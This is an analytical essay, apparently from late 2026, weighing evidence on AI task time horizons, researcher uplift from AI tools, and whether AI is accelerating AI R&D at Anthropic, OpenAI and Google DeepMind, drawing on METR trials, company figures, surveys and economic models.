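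But progress on these tasks can be quick. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next round in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important results.

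These tests are more relevant to the later milestones. An Automated Coder needs to do long engineering tasks, which agents already do for days at a time. A Superhuman AI Researcher also needs research taste, which METR's time horizon measures very little.

### Are the benchmark horizons too long?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the new company data to criticize forecasts that extrapolate METR's trend. He calculated 80% horizons from OpenAI's figures and from similar ones that Google had published for its Gemini 4 Argon model, then compared them with the horizons implied by the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the one calculated from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. The horizons projected in *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times as long.

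Naam also made the comparison using the frontier estimate of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The rough curve fitted to OpenAI's October figures gives 16 minutes, so Naam's reading of the OpenAI data is reasonable. It is less clear that the frontier estimate and the company horizons measure the same thing.

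Part of the gap between METR's and OpenAI's figures may come from how they measure human time. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting task lengths, points out that METR's timings come from people who knew the field but not the particular task. A newcomer may need four hours for a repair that the engineer who wrote the code could make in one. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to what its own staff would need, they assign shorter times to equally hard work.

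The standard of success also differs. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic score, while a researcher's request may be vague, and OpenAI doesn't count a task as an unaided success if the researcher had to clarify it. Naam could fairly reply that vague requests are part of real work. Passing a test is also easier than producing useful work. METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes from recent agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified. By the maintainers' standard, an AI that passed every test would succeed only about half the time, so it would have no 80% horizon.

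An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, such as a request to fix a fault in a system that the agent has no permission to change. METR tries to remove such tasks, but real workloads contain them. Suppose the AI in the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, receives a workload in which 15% of tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it must succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which it can do only if they take people 15 minutes or less. Its 80% horizon therefore falls from one hour to 15 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only from 4 hours to 2.8. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections that critics have raised. Nobody outside the companies knows how common these tasks are.

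The selection of tasks could bias the result either way. Researchers may avoid giving agents tasks they expect them to fail, which would make agents look more capable than they are. They may also do easy tasks themselves, or give agents only the tasks that simpler tools can't do, which would make agents look less capable than they are.

The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore poor estimates of how far METR's measurements are off, especially since the longer horizons in the comparison are inferred from another index. But Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of a day doesn't mean a company can hand an agent a day of research and expect to get it back finished. Forecasts that assume it does will predict automation too early.

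The delay depends on whether the gap is growing. If real-world horizons stay 33 times shorter, they are about five doublings behind, which is 20 months if horizons double every four months and about three years if they double every seven. Short real-world horizons today are therefore compatible with fast growth, and with automation of much of the work within a few years.

Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend predict. The implied 80% horizon also grew little between March and October. If this continues, the delay will keep getting longer. But the implied 50% horizon grew at nearly METR's pace over the same seven months, so the conclusion depends on which success rate matters for automating research.

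One reader of *METR Time Horizons* suggests choosing between them by whether failures have serious consequences or the work is hard to check, since either makes a high success rate necessary. A company can test a piece of code and discard it if it fails, so an agent that succeeds half the time can already save a lot of work. A wrong finding like GPT-6 Astra's is much harder to discard, because somebody first has to notice that it is wrong. The slow growth of the 80% horizon is therefore a bigger obstacle to fully automated research than to automated coding.

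Even the slow growth is uncertain, because OpenAI compares different requests in different months. The agents have improved more than the figures show if OpenAI's researchers now give them harder work of the same length, and less if the researchers have learned which requests agents handle well. OpenAI could separate these effects by having each new model repeat the same sample of old requests.

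## How much faster does AI make AI researchers?

Uplift is how much more researchers get done with AI than they would without it. Agents' success rates don't measure this, and it is hard to estimate because nobody observes what the same researchers would have produced without AI. Estimates for Anthropic in the spring of 2026 range from about 1.5x to 4x.

### Trials with and without AI

The cleanest way to measure the speedup is a randomised trial. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The 19% figure is now out of date, since the AI tools dated from February to June 2025. But the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still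 the main reason to distrust self-reported speedups.

METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

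One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it. Suppose this developer has one such task, plus an ordinary one that takes 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI. AI cuts the total from 30 hours to 11, an uplift of 2.7x. If only the ordinary task enters the trial, the measured uplift is 1.1x.

A reanalysis of the data gives some reason to doubt that the missing tasks hide an effect that large. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that AI saved 6% of the time overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with it. The developers were right that AI would help more on those tasks, but they seem to have overestimated how much. Still, AI may have helped most on the tasks they held back.

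Task times also became harder to measure. Developers who ran several agents at once worked on other things while they waited, and some had trouble saying how long any one task had taken. One developer didn't complete any of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR now calls its new data only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, and is changing the study's design. Neither trial measured researchers at a frontier AI company, where the speed-up matters most for the forecasts.

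### What the companies count

AI companies have far more data about their own staff, but no control group. Anthropic has published the most.

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | Over 80% (May 2026) | Over 90% (September 2026) |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | Over 45 times (third quarter of 2026) |
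| Share of AI research and development work led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

The earlier code figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, and the later ones from the company's October 2026 securities filing. In September, Anthropic published the estimates of work led by Claude.

The share of code written by AI measures only who typed it. An engineer may spend a whole morning telling Claude what to write, reading the result and asking for corrections, without contributing a line. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. That is compatible with Anthropic's figures, because a change typed entirely by AI can still need a person to steer it.

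The share of work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which suggests that delegation is changing very quickly. This measure is closer to what forecasters want to know, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work. The share doesn't show how much faster researchers work, because supervising can take anywhere from a minute to most of a day.

Code per engineer at least measures an amount of output. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one passage and a longer period in another, but this matters little because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. The later figure is stranger because it implies that output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. Also, if output per engineer was 45 times its 2024 level and Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code, the other 10% would be four and a half times what each engineer produced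 in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. It is implausible that engineers are writing that much more code themselves, so either Claude's share is well above 90% or the figures count code inconsistently.

More code also means more for people to check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Adding agents raises output little if they spend their time waiting, so further gains depend partly on agents needing less supervision.

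Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic's figures rose only because it hired more productive people. The finding doesn't show how much the extra output was worth.

Epoch AI has tried to measure output from outside, using the public code repository for OpenAI's Codex. It had three frontier models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing fraction of days, one contributor's changes add up to more than 24 hours of such work. That is at least three times what a person could do by hand in an eight-hour day, if the estimates are right and the contributor didn't begin the work earlier. The method also counts a change that would take a day to reproduce as a day's work even if nobody needed it.

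### From eight times the code to an uplift

Eight times the code would mean eight times the research only if researchers did nothing but write code, and if each line was worth as much as before. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR, the lead author of its original time-horizon paper, tried to work out what the eightfold figure does imply. The simplest version of the model is:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

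If code output rises by a factor of M, the uplift is M^β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. The other half covers thinking, planning experiments, writing and talking to colleagues, and Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with any of it. With M at 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

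This version assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between coding and other work. Nobody knows the true value, so Kwa repeated the calculation for other values, assuming researchers always divide their time in the most productive way.

| σ | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
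| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes whether coding and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, researchers respond to faster coding by moving to the other work, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times the code in the little coding time they have left. If they are substitutes, researchers shift their time to coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same output. Kwa considers values of σ (the elasticity of substitution) below 0.5 implausible, since they would mean that Anthropic's staff spend less than 17% of their time coding and code more than 23 times as fast as before.

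The stability is partly a coincidence. σ has almost no effect on the answer when M is close to e², or about 7.4, and 8 happens to be close to that. The third-quarter figure of 45 is much further away, and with it the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5, 6.7 if σ is 1, and about 12 if σ is 2. We can therefore infer less about research from the larger figure.

Kwa then drops the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally, and instead assumes that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code. If each kind used to take half of all coding time, an eightfold rise in total lines means low-stakes code became 23 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. The uplift falls to about 2.5, and it stays between 2.3 and 2.7 if low-stakes code used to take anywhere from 30% to 90% of coding time.

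The bigger problem is that a line of code may represent less work than it did in 2024. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordier code accounts for more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the baseline, so the later rise to 8 times can't come mainly from AI replacing people who write shorter code.

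Researchers may also be producing code that does little for research. At METR, Kwa has seen people use AI to build a diagram of every dependency in a project, or redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Some do it because working with agents is fun. The model accounts for extra code having less value, but it assumes researchers would stop before wasting their time.

These problems compound. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is nearly worthless, eight times as many lines contain only 2.7 times as much useful code, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6. The result also depends heavily on β, the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. If β was less than a third, the simple formula gives an uplift below 2 even without other corrections. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β but doesn't vary it.

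The basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2, however, if AI makes the rest of a researcher's work even 1.3 times as productive. Kwa's own estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree. Given this derivation, it is hard to argue that Anthropic's engineers have gained almost nothing. But it can't show that the uplift exceeds 2 until somebody measures how much of the new code is useful, which Anthropic could do with its own data.

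### What researchers say about themselves

The other way to estimate uplift is to ask people how much AI speeds up their work. A thread that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong gives figures from Anthropic's system card (the technical report released with a model) for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late 2025. Heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, though Anthropic asked fewer than 20 people. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, and the median answer was 4.

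Redwood Research objected that this number could mean several things. It might mean that AI is as useful as having everybody work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It might mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many staff, which helps much less because extra people have to coordinate and can't shorten a series of steps that depend on one another. Or it might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is an even smaller benefit if people chose that work because AI made it easy.

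Using the first meaning, which Kwa also uses, Redwood Research's own low-confidence guess was about 1.55, or 1.75 for engineering alone. It suspected that well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Kwa's simple formula gives 1.55 if today's eightfold code output is worth only 2.4 times the output of 2024. That discount is large, but not much larger than the combined discount for wordy and worthless code.

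The dispute affects forecast dates. If Redwood Research believed in a true fourfold uplift, its median for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. It therefore complained that Anthropic had published almost no details of the poll, which was nearly the only direct public evidence of uplift from a model that outsiders couldn't use. It would rather hear from employees who understand the different definitions than from a representative sample who don't.

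Anthropic later said that the true uplift in March was probably somewhat lower than 4. It also said that it had asked about output on projects people would have been working on anyway, which should exclude work they took on only because AI made it easy. But it's hard for respondents to separate the two kinds of work. Anthropic's own essay describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes cut one class of errors a thousandfold, but no manager would have assigned a person to them for four years, so counting them as four years of output greatly exaggerates what Anthropic gained.

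METR (2026) tried to measure speed and value separately in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. In METR's example of how these can differ, a researcher spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't affect the rest of the week's work. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long, even if the website adds little value. METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents are making this kind of comparison.

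Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know the earlier trial well, reported the smallest gains of any group. Their estimates may be better calibrated, or the trial may have made them too cautious.

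Respondents also put their uplift in March 2025 at 1.3, close to what the developers in METR's first trial believed at the time. The trial measured an uplift of about 0.84, so those developers overestimated their productivity by a factor of roughly 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's 4 by the same factor gives about 2.7, not far from Kwa's estimate. But there is little reason to think the bias has stayed constant, because people now have much more practice with the tools and use them for different work.

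Surveys can also err in the other direction. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised a different and much smaller Anthropic survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was zero would have given the same answer.

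The survey also opened by telling employees that Anthropic would use it to help determine whether the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Five at first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic followed up only with them. One never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short of that level. METR saw no sign of strong pressure and agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but based that view on other evidence. The survey's wording and follow-ups would tend to make AI look less capable, whereas questions about personal speed tend to make it look more capable.

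Self-reported uplift at Anthropic has since risen to about 12. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a true uplift of 12 would make overall AI progress almost three times as fast by Redwood Research's preferred conversion, while METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about twice as fast. The 12 could still be right, because Redwood Research also considers it somewhat plausible that labour matters much less relative to compute, in which case even an uplift of 12 would not double the pace. But the record of these surveys gives no reason to take the 12 at face value. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity, who have less reason to mistake being busy for doing useful work.

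## Is AI progress already accelerating because of AI?

Researchers can get much more done without AI models improving any faster, so measuring uplift isn't enough to tell whether progress has sped up. That requires comparing successive models, including those a company uses internally and never releases. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR the data to do this. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

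### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. It drew on about fifteen interviews and on data about benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI usage. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR did learn when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

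METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores appear to have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, based on a reader's replot of METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). Dividing by METR's central estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
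|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is wider because an index has to convert benchmark scores into units of ability, usually by assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. On a standard S-shaped curve, going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark requires almost four times the gain in ability that going from 50% to 55% does. Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks, so the measured pace depends increasingly on the assumed curve. METR found that most of the alternative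 curves fitted the data about equally well.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 is probably too low.

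The finding also applies only to well-specified tasks, which software or another model can grade. Agents do much worse on open-ended research, and METR doesn't know how far the gains carry over to it. Most of the METR team agreed with the overall judgement.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

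The 80% is a guess. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". So far, AI seems to have sped up research mainly by helping people do it.

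### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR named the types of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

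Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend but not the reasoning that links it to AI. They also can't check METR's judgement that it saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That judgement matters a great deal for takeoff, and it is the one the public has the least evidence for.

The redacted material may be less conclusive than the redactions suggest. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. METR kept control of its conclusions and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

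An earlier case shows how much private information can matter. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though Anthropic also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

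### The uplift that a doubling requires

AI can double the overall pace of progress only if it makes researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, uses three steps to estimate how much faster they would need to be.

The first step converts the speed-up in overall progress into a speed-up in software progress. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and software. Suppose software normally supplies two-thirds of this growth and training compute one-third. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to grow 2.5 times as fast to double the total. If software normally supplies half, it has to grow three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how large the overall speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

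Software progress depends on both labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that they matter equally and that neither is a strict bottleneck (an elasticity of substitution of 1), so software progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute. If experiment compute also stays on its old trend, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the software speed-up, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

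The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that has progressed faster for several months has also used up its easy ideas faster, so it needs more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra suggests that this raises the required uplift to about 10, but says it could be substantially more or less. Like Redwood Research, Cotra uses an uplift of 10 to mean that researchers do everything ten times as fast, not that there are ten times as many of them.

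The steps are reasonable, but the answer is sensitive to each one. Redwood Research gives labour slightly more weight than compute (0.55 against 0.45), which lowers the uplift needed for a 2.5-fold software speed-up from about 6 to about 5. The allowance for ideas getting harder to find could also be much larger than Cotra's. If software efficiency normally triples every year and each doubling makes further progress a third slower, six months at 2.5 times the old pace would raise the required uplift from about 6 to about 17.

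Cotra points out that 10 is close to the uplift of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. The match is weak support, because people badly overestimate their own speed-up. Conversely, if a doubling takes an uplift of 10 or 17, and the true uplift is nearer 3, then something other than AI labour must have caused much of the doubling.

### More chips for experiments

Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, thinks the missing factor is experiment compute, which Anthropic uses to test ideas. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. Cotra's derivation assumes that experiment compute stayed on trend.

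If Anthropic has twice as much experiment compute as the old trend would have given it, software progress in Redwood Research's model speeds up by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, even with no additional help from AI. With software supplying two-thirds of progress, the overall pace becomes 1.24 times the old one, about a quarter of the way to a doubling.

Tadepalli has no data on how much compute Anthropic uses for experiments, and argues from incentives. When researchers become more productive, each chip they can use for experiments becomes more valuable, so a sensible company buys more chips or moves some from other uses. It would be strange for Anthropic to see a huge uplift in productivity and not add chips for experiments. Anthropic could also afford to buy more, since Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year.

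METR's finding requires a much smaller uplift if labour and experiment compute both rise by the same factor above trend. An uplift of 2.5 is then enough to make software progress 2.5 times as fast. That is close to Kwa's estimate for coding agents at Anthropic, and much more plausible than 10. It is still too low if progress has already slowed because ideas are harder to find, but the extra compute would reduce that problem too.

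Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% if experiment compute did grow in proportion to uplift. A rough calculation gives a consistent result. METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration, and labour, with a weight of 0.55, would account for 55% of that, or 44% of the total.

Whether the rest is "due to AI" depends on what we are asking. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused the whole acceleration. But only the part that comes from labour is evidence about a software-driven explosion, in which progress would accelerate without extra chips.

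Tadepalli also tests high estimates of uplift by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. In Redwood Research's model, slowing every researcher down sevenfold does as much damage as losing 91% of experiment compute or 98% of researchers. If AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times faster, losing frontier AI would hurt the company as much as either loss. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

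OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount. Both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. The comparison leaves out whatever AI was already contributing by then, which suits a question about acceleration since October 2025. The answers are hypothetical and come from a different company, and Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher. They are still a useful check, because researchers are less likely to accidentally exaggerate how much headcount they would give up than to exaggerate a speedup like "12 times as fast".

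### A late change in training methods

Another possibility is that Anthropic went through a change that OpenAI had gone through a year earlier. The argument comes from nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the public ECI began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's scores did not speed up then, but they began rising about twice as fast in late 2025.

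Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credits AI agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup needs a different explanation, since Anthropic could have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

The shape of the trends gives this some support, since both look roughly straight after the break. AI's contribution to Anthropic's research was growing rapidly throughout 2026, so if AI had caused the faster pace, progress should have kept speeding up instead of settling at a new rate. METR's account, in which other factors mattered most in late 2025 and AI mattered most later, can produce a straight line only if AI's contribution grew about as fast as the others faded. That could have happened, and the scores are also too few and too noisy to rule out a slight upward curve.

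Anthropic shared data with METR that bear directly on this question. They include measures of reinforcement learning and the training compute in each domain, according to METR's list, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If METR's conclusion about training compute covers reinforcement learning, then Anthropic can't have sped up merely by using more compute for it, though it may have learned to do reinforcement learning better. METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how well it has answered nostalgebraist.

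Model size is a related explanation. Claude Mythos was a new, larger class of model, and releasing a larger model gives a company a jump in scores that it can't repeat every few months. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. But the unreleased models' scores kept rising quickly after the jump, which doesn't fit that explanation. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's earlier system cards, to 1.9.

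A jump and a faster trend could both have happened. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits METR's graph well. If so, Anthropic has sped up, though by less than METR's central estimate, and part of the past year's progress was a one-off.

### The public index and OpenAI's pretraining loss

If AI were speeding up research everywhere, we would expect other measures of progress to rise faster too. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score on its public index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, which was ahead of that trend, but one model is not enough to establish a new trend.

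The best score across companies can also start rising faster when no single company's progress has sped up. Todd describes this effect in revenue, where OpenAI has been growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and Anthropic by a factor of 10. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, the industry's growth rate rises even if each company's growth rate stays the same. Likewise, when a company whose scores are rising faster overtakes the leader, the best score starts rising at that company's pace.

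Pretraining loss shows a much sharper acceleration. It measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the large training run and before post-training. Lower values are better. In November, OpenAI published the loss for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

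The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14% a year. At these rates, OpenAI's loss fell more in the nine months after February than in the previous three years. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its training compute, predict a slowdown instead.

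The factor of seven partly reflects how little OpenAI's pretraining had improved before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If it had been falling by 0.05 a year then, the recent rate would be only three times as fast. The measurement may also be unreliable, because the sample of code is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens along the way. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact.

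gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, when the loss began to drop, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used the chips it had accumulated for a few larger training runs. The largest runs probably take three or four months, so there was time for this before GPT-6.2 Astra.

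If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. OpenAI has an unreleased model with an even lower loss, so the fall hasn't slowed yet, but a few training runs in quick succession could also explain that. The loss data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has sped up, but weak evidence about why.

A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into a more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capabilities and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and stressed the same limitation.

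In OpenAI's recent models, by contrast, the loss has broken sharply from its trend, while the ECI and the MCI, an index that Kinniment and colleagues use in METR's tests of public models, have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a finished model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and models differ in how much they gain from doing so. A model could therefore become much better at prediction without improving as much at long tasks. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it has reviewed its note on this less thoroughly than its usual research.

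### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index rose at a steady rate, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

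In an interview reported by The News International on November 29, Google DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). His remark may reflect a real change in the weeks after the October report. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

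Tadepalli sees Google DeepMind's recent results as evidence against a large effect of AI on research. In the spring of 2026, its best public model was far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. By November the company had roughly caught up, even though its researchers had presumably been working with weaker internal models. If AI assistance were now decisive, the company with the best assistants should have pulled further ahead.

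That argument shows that other inputs can still outweigh uplift, but not that uplift is small, because Google has enormous computing resources and public releases may not reveal how far ahead a rival's unreleased models are. If Google DeepMind caught up by spending more on compute, its recovery also fits Tadepalli's explanation of what happened at Anthropic.

### Which part of the feedback loop is stronger?

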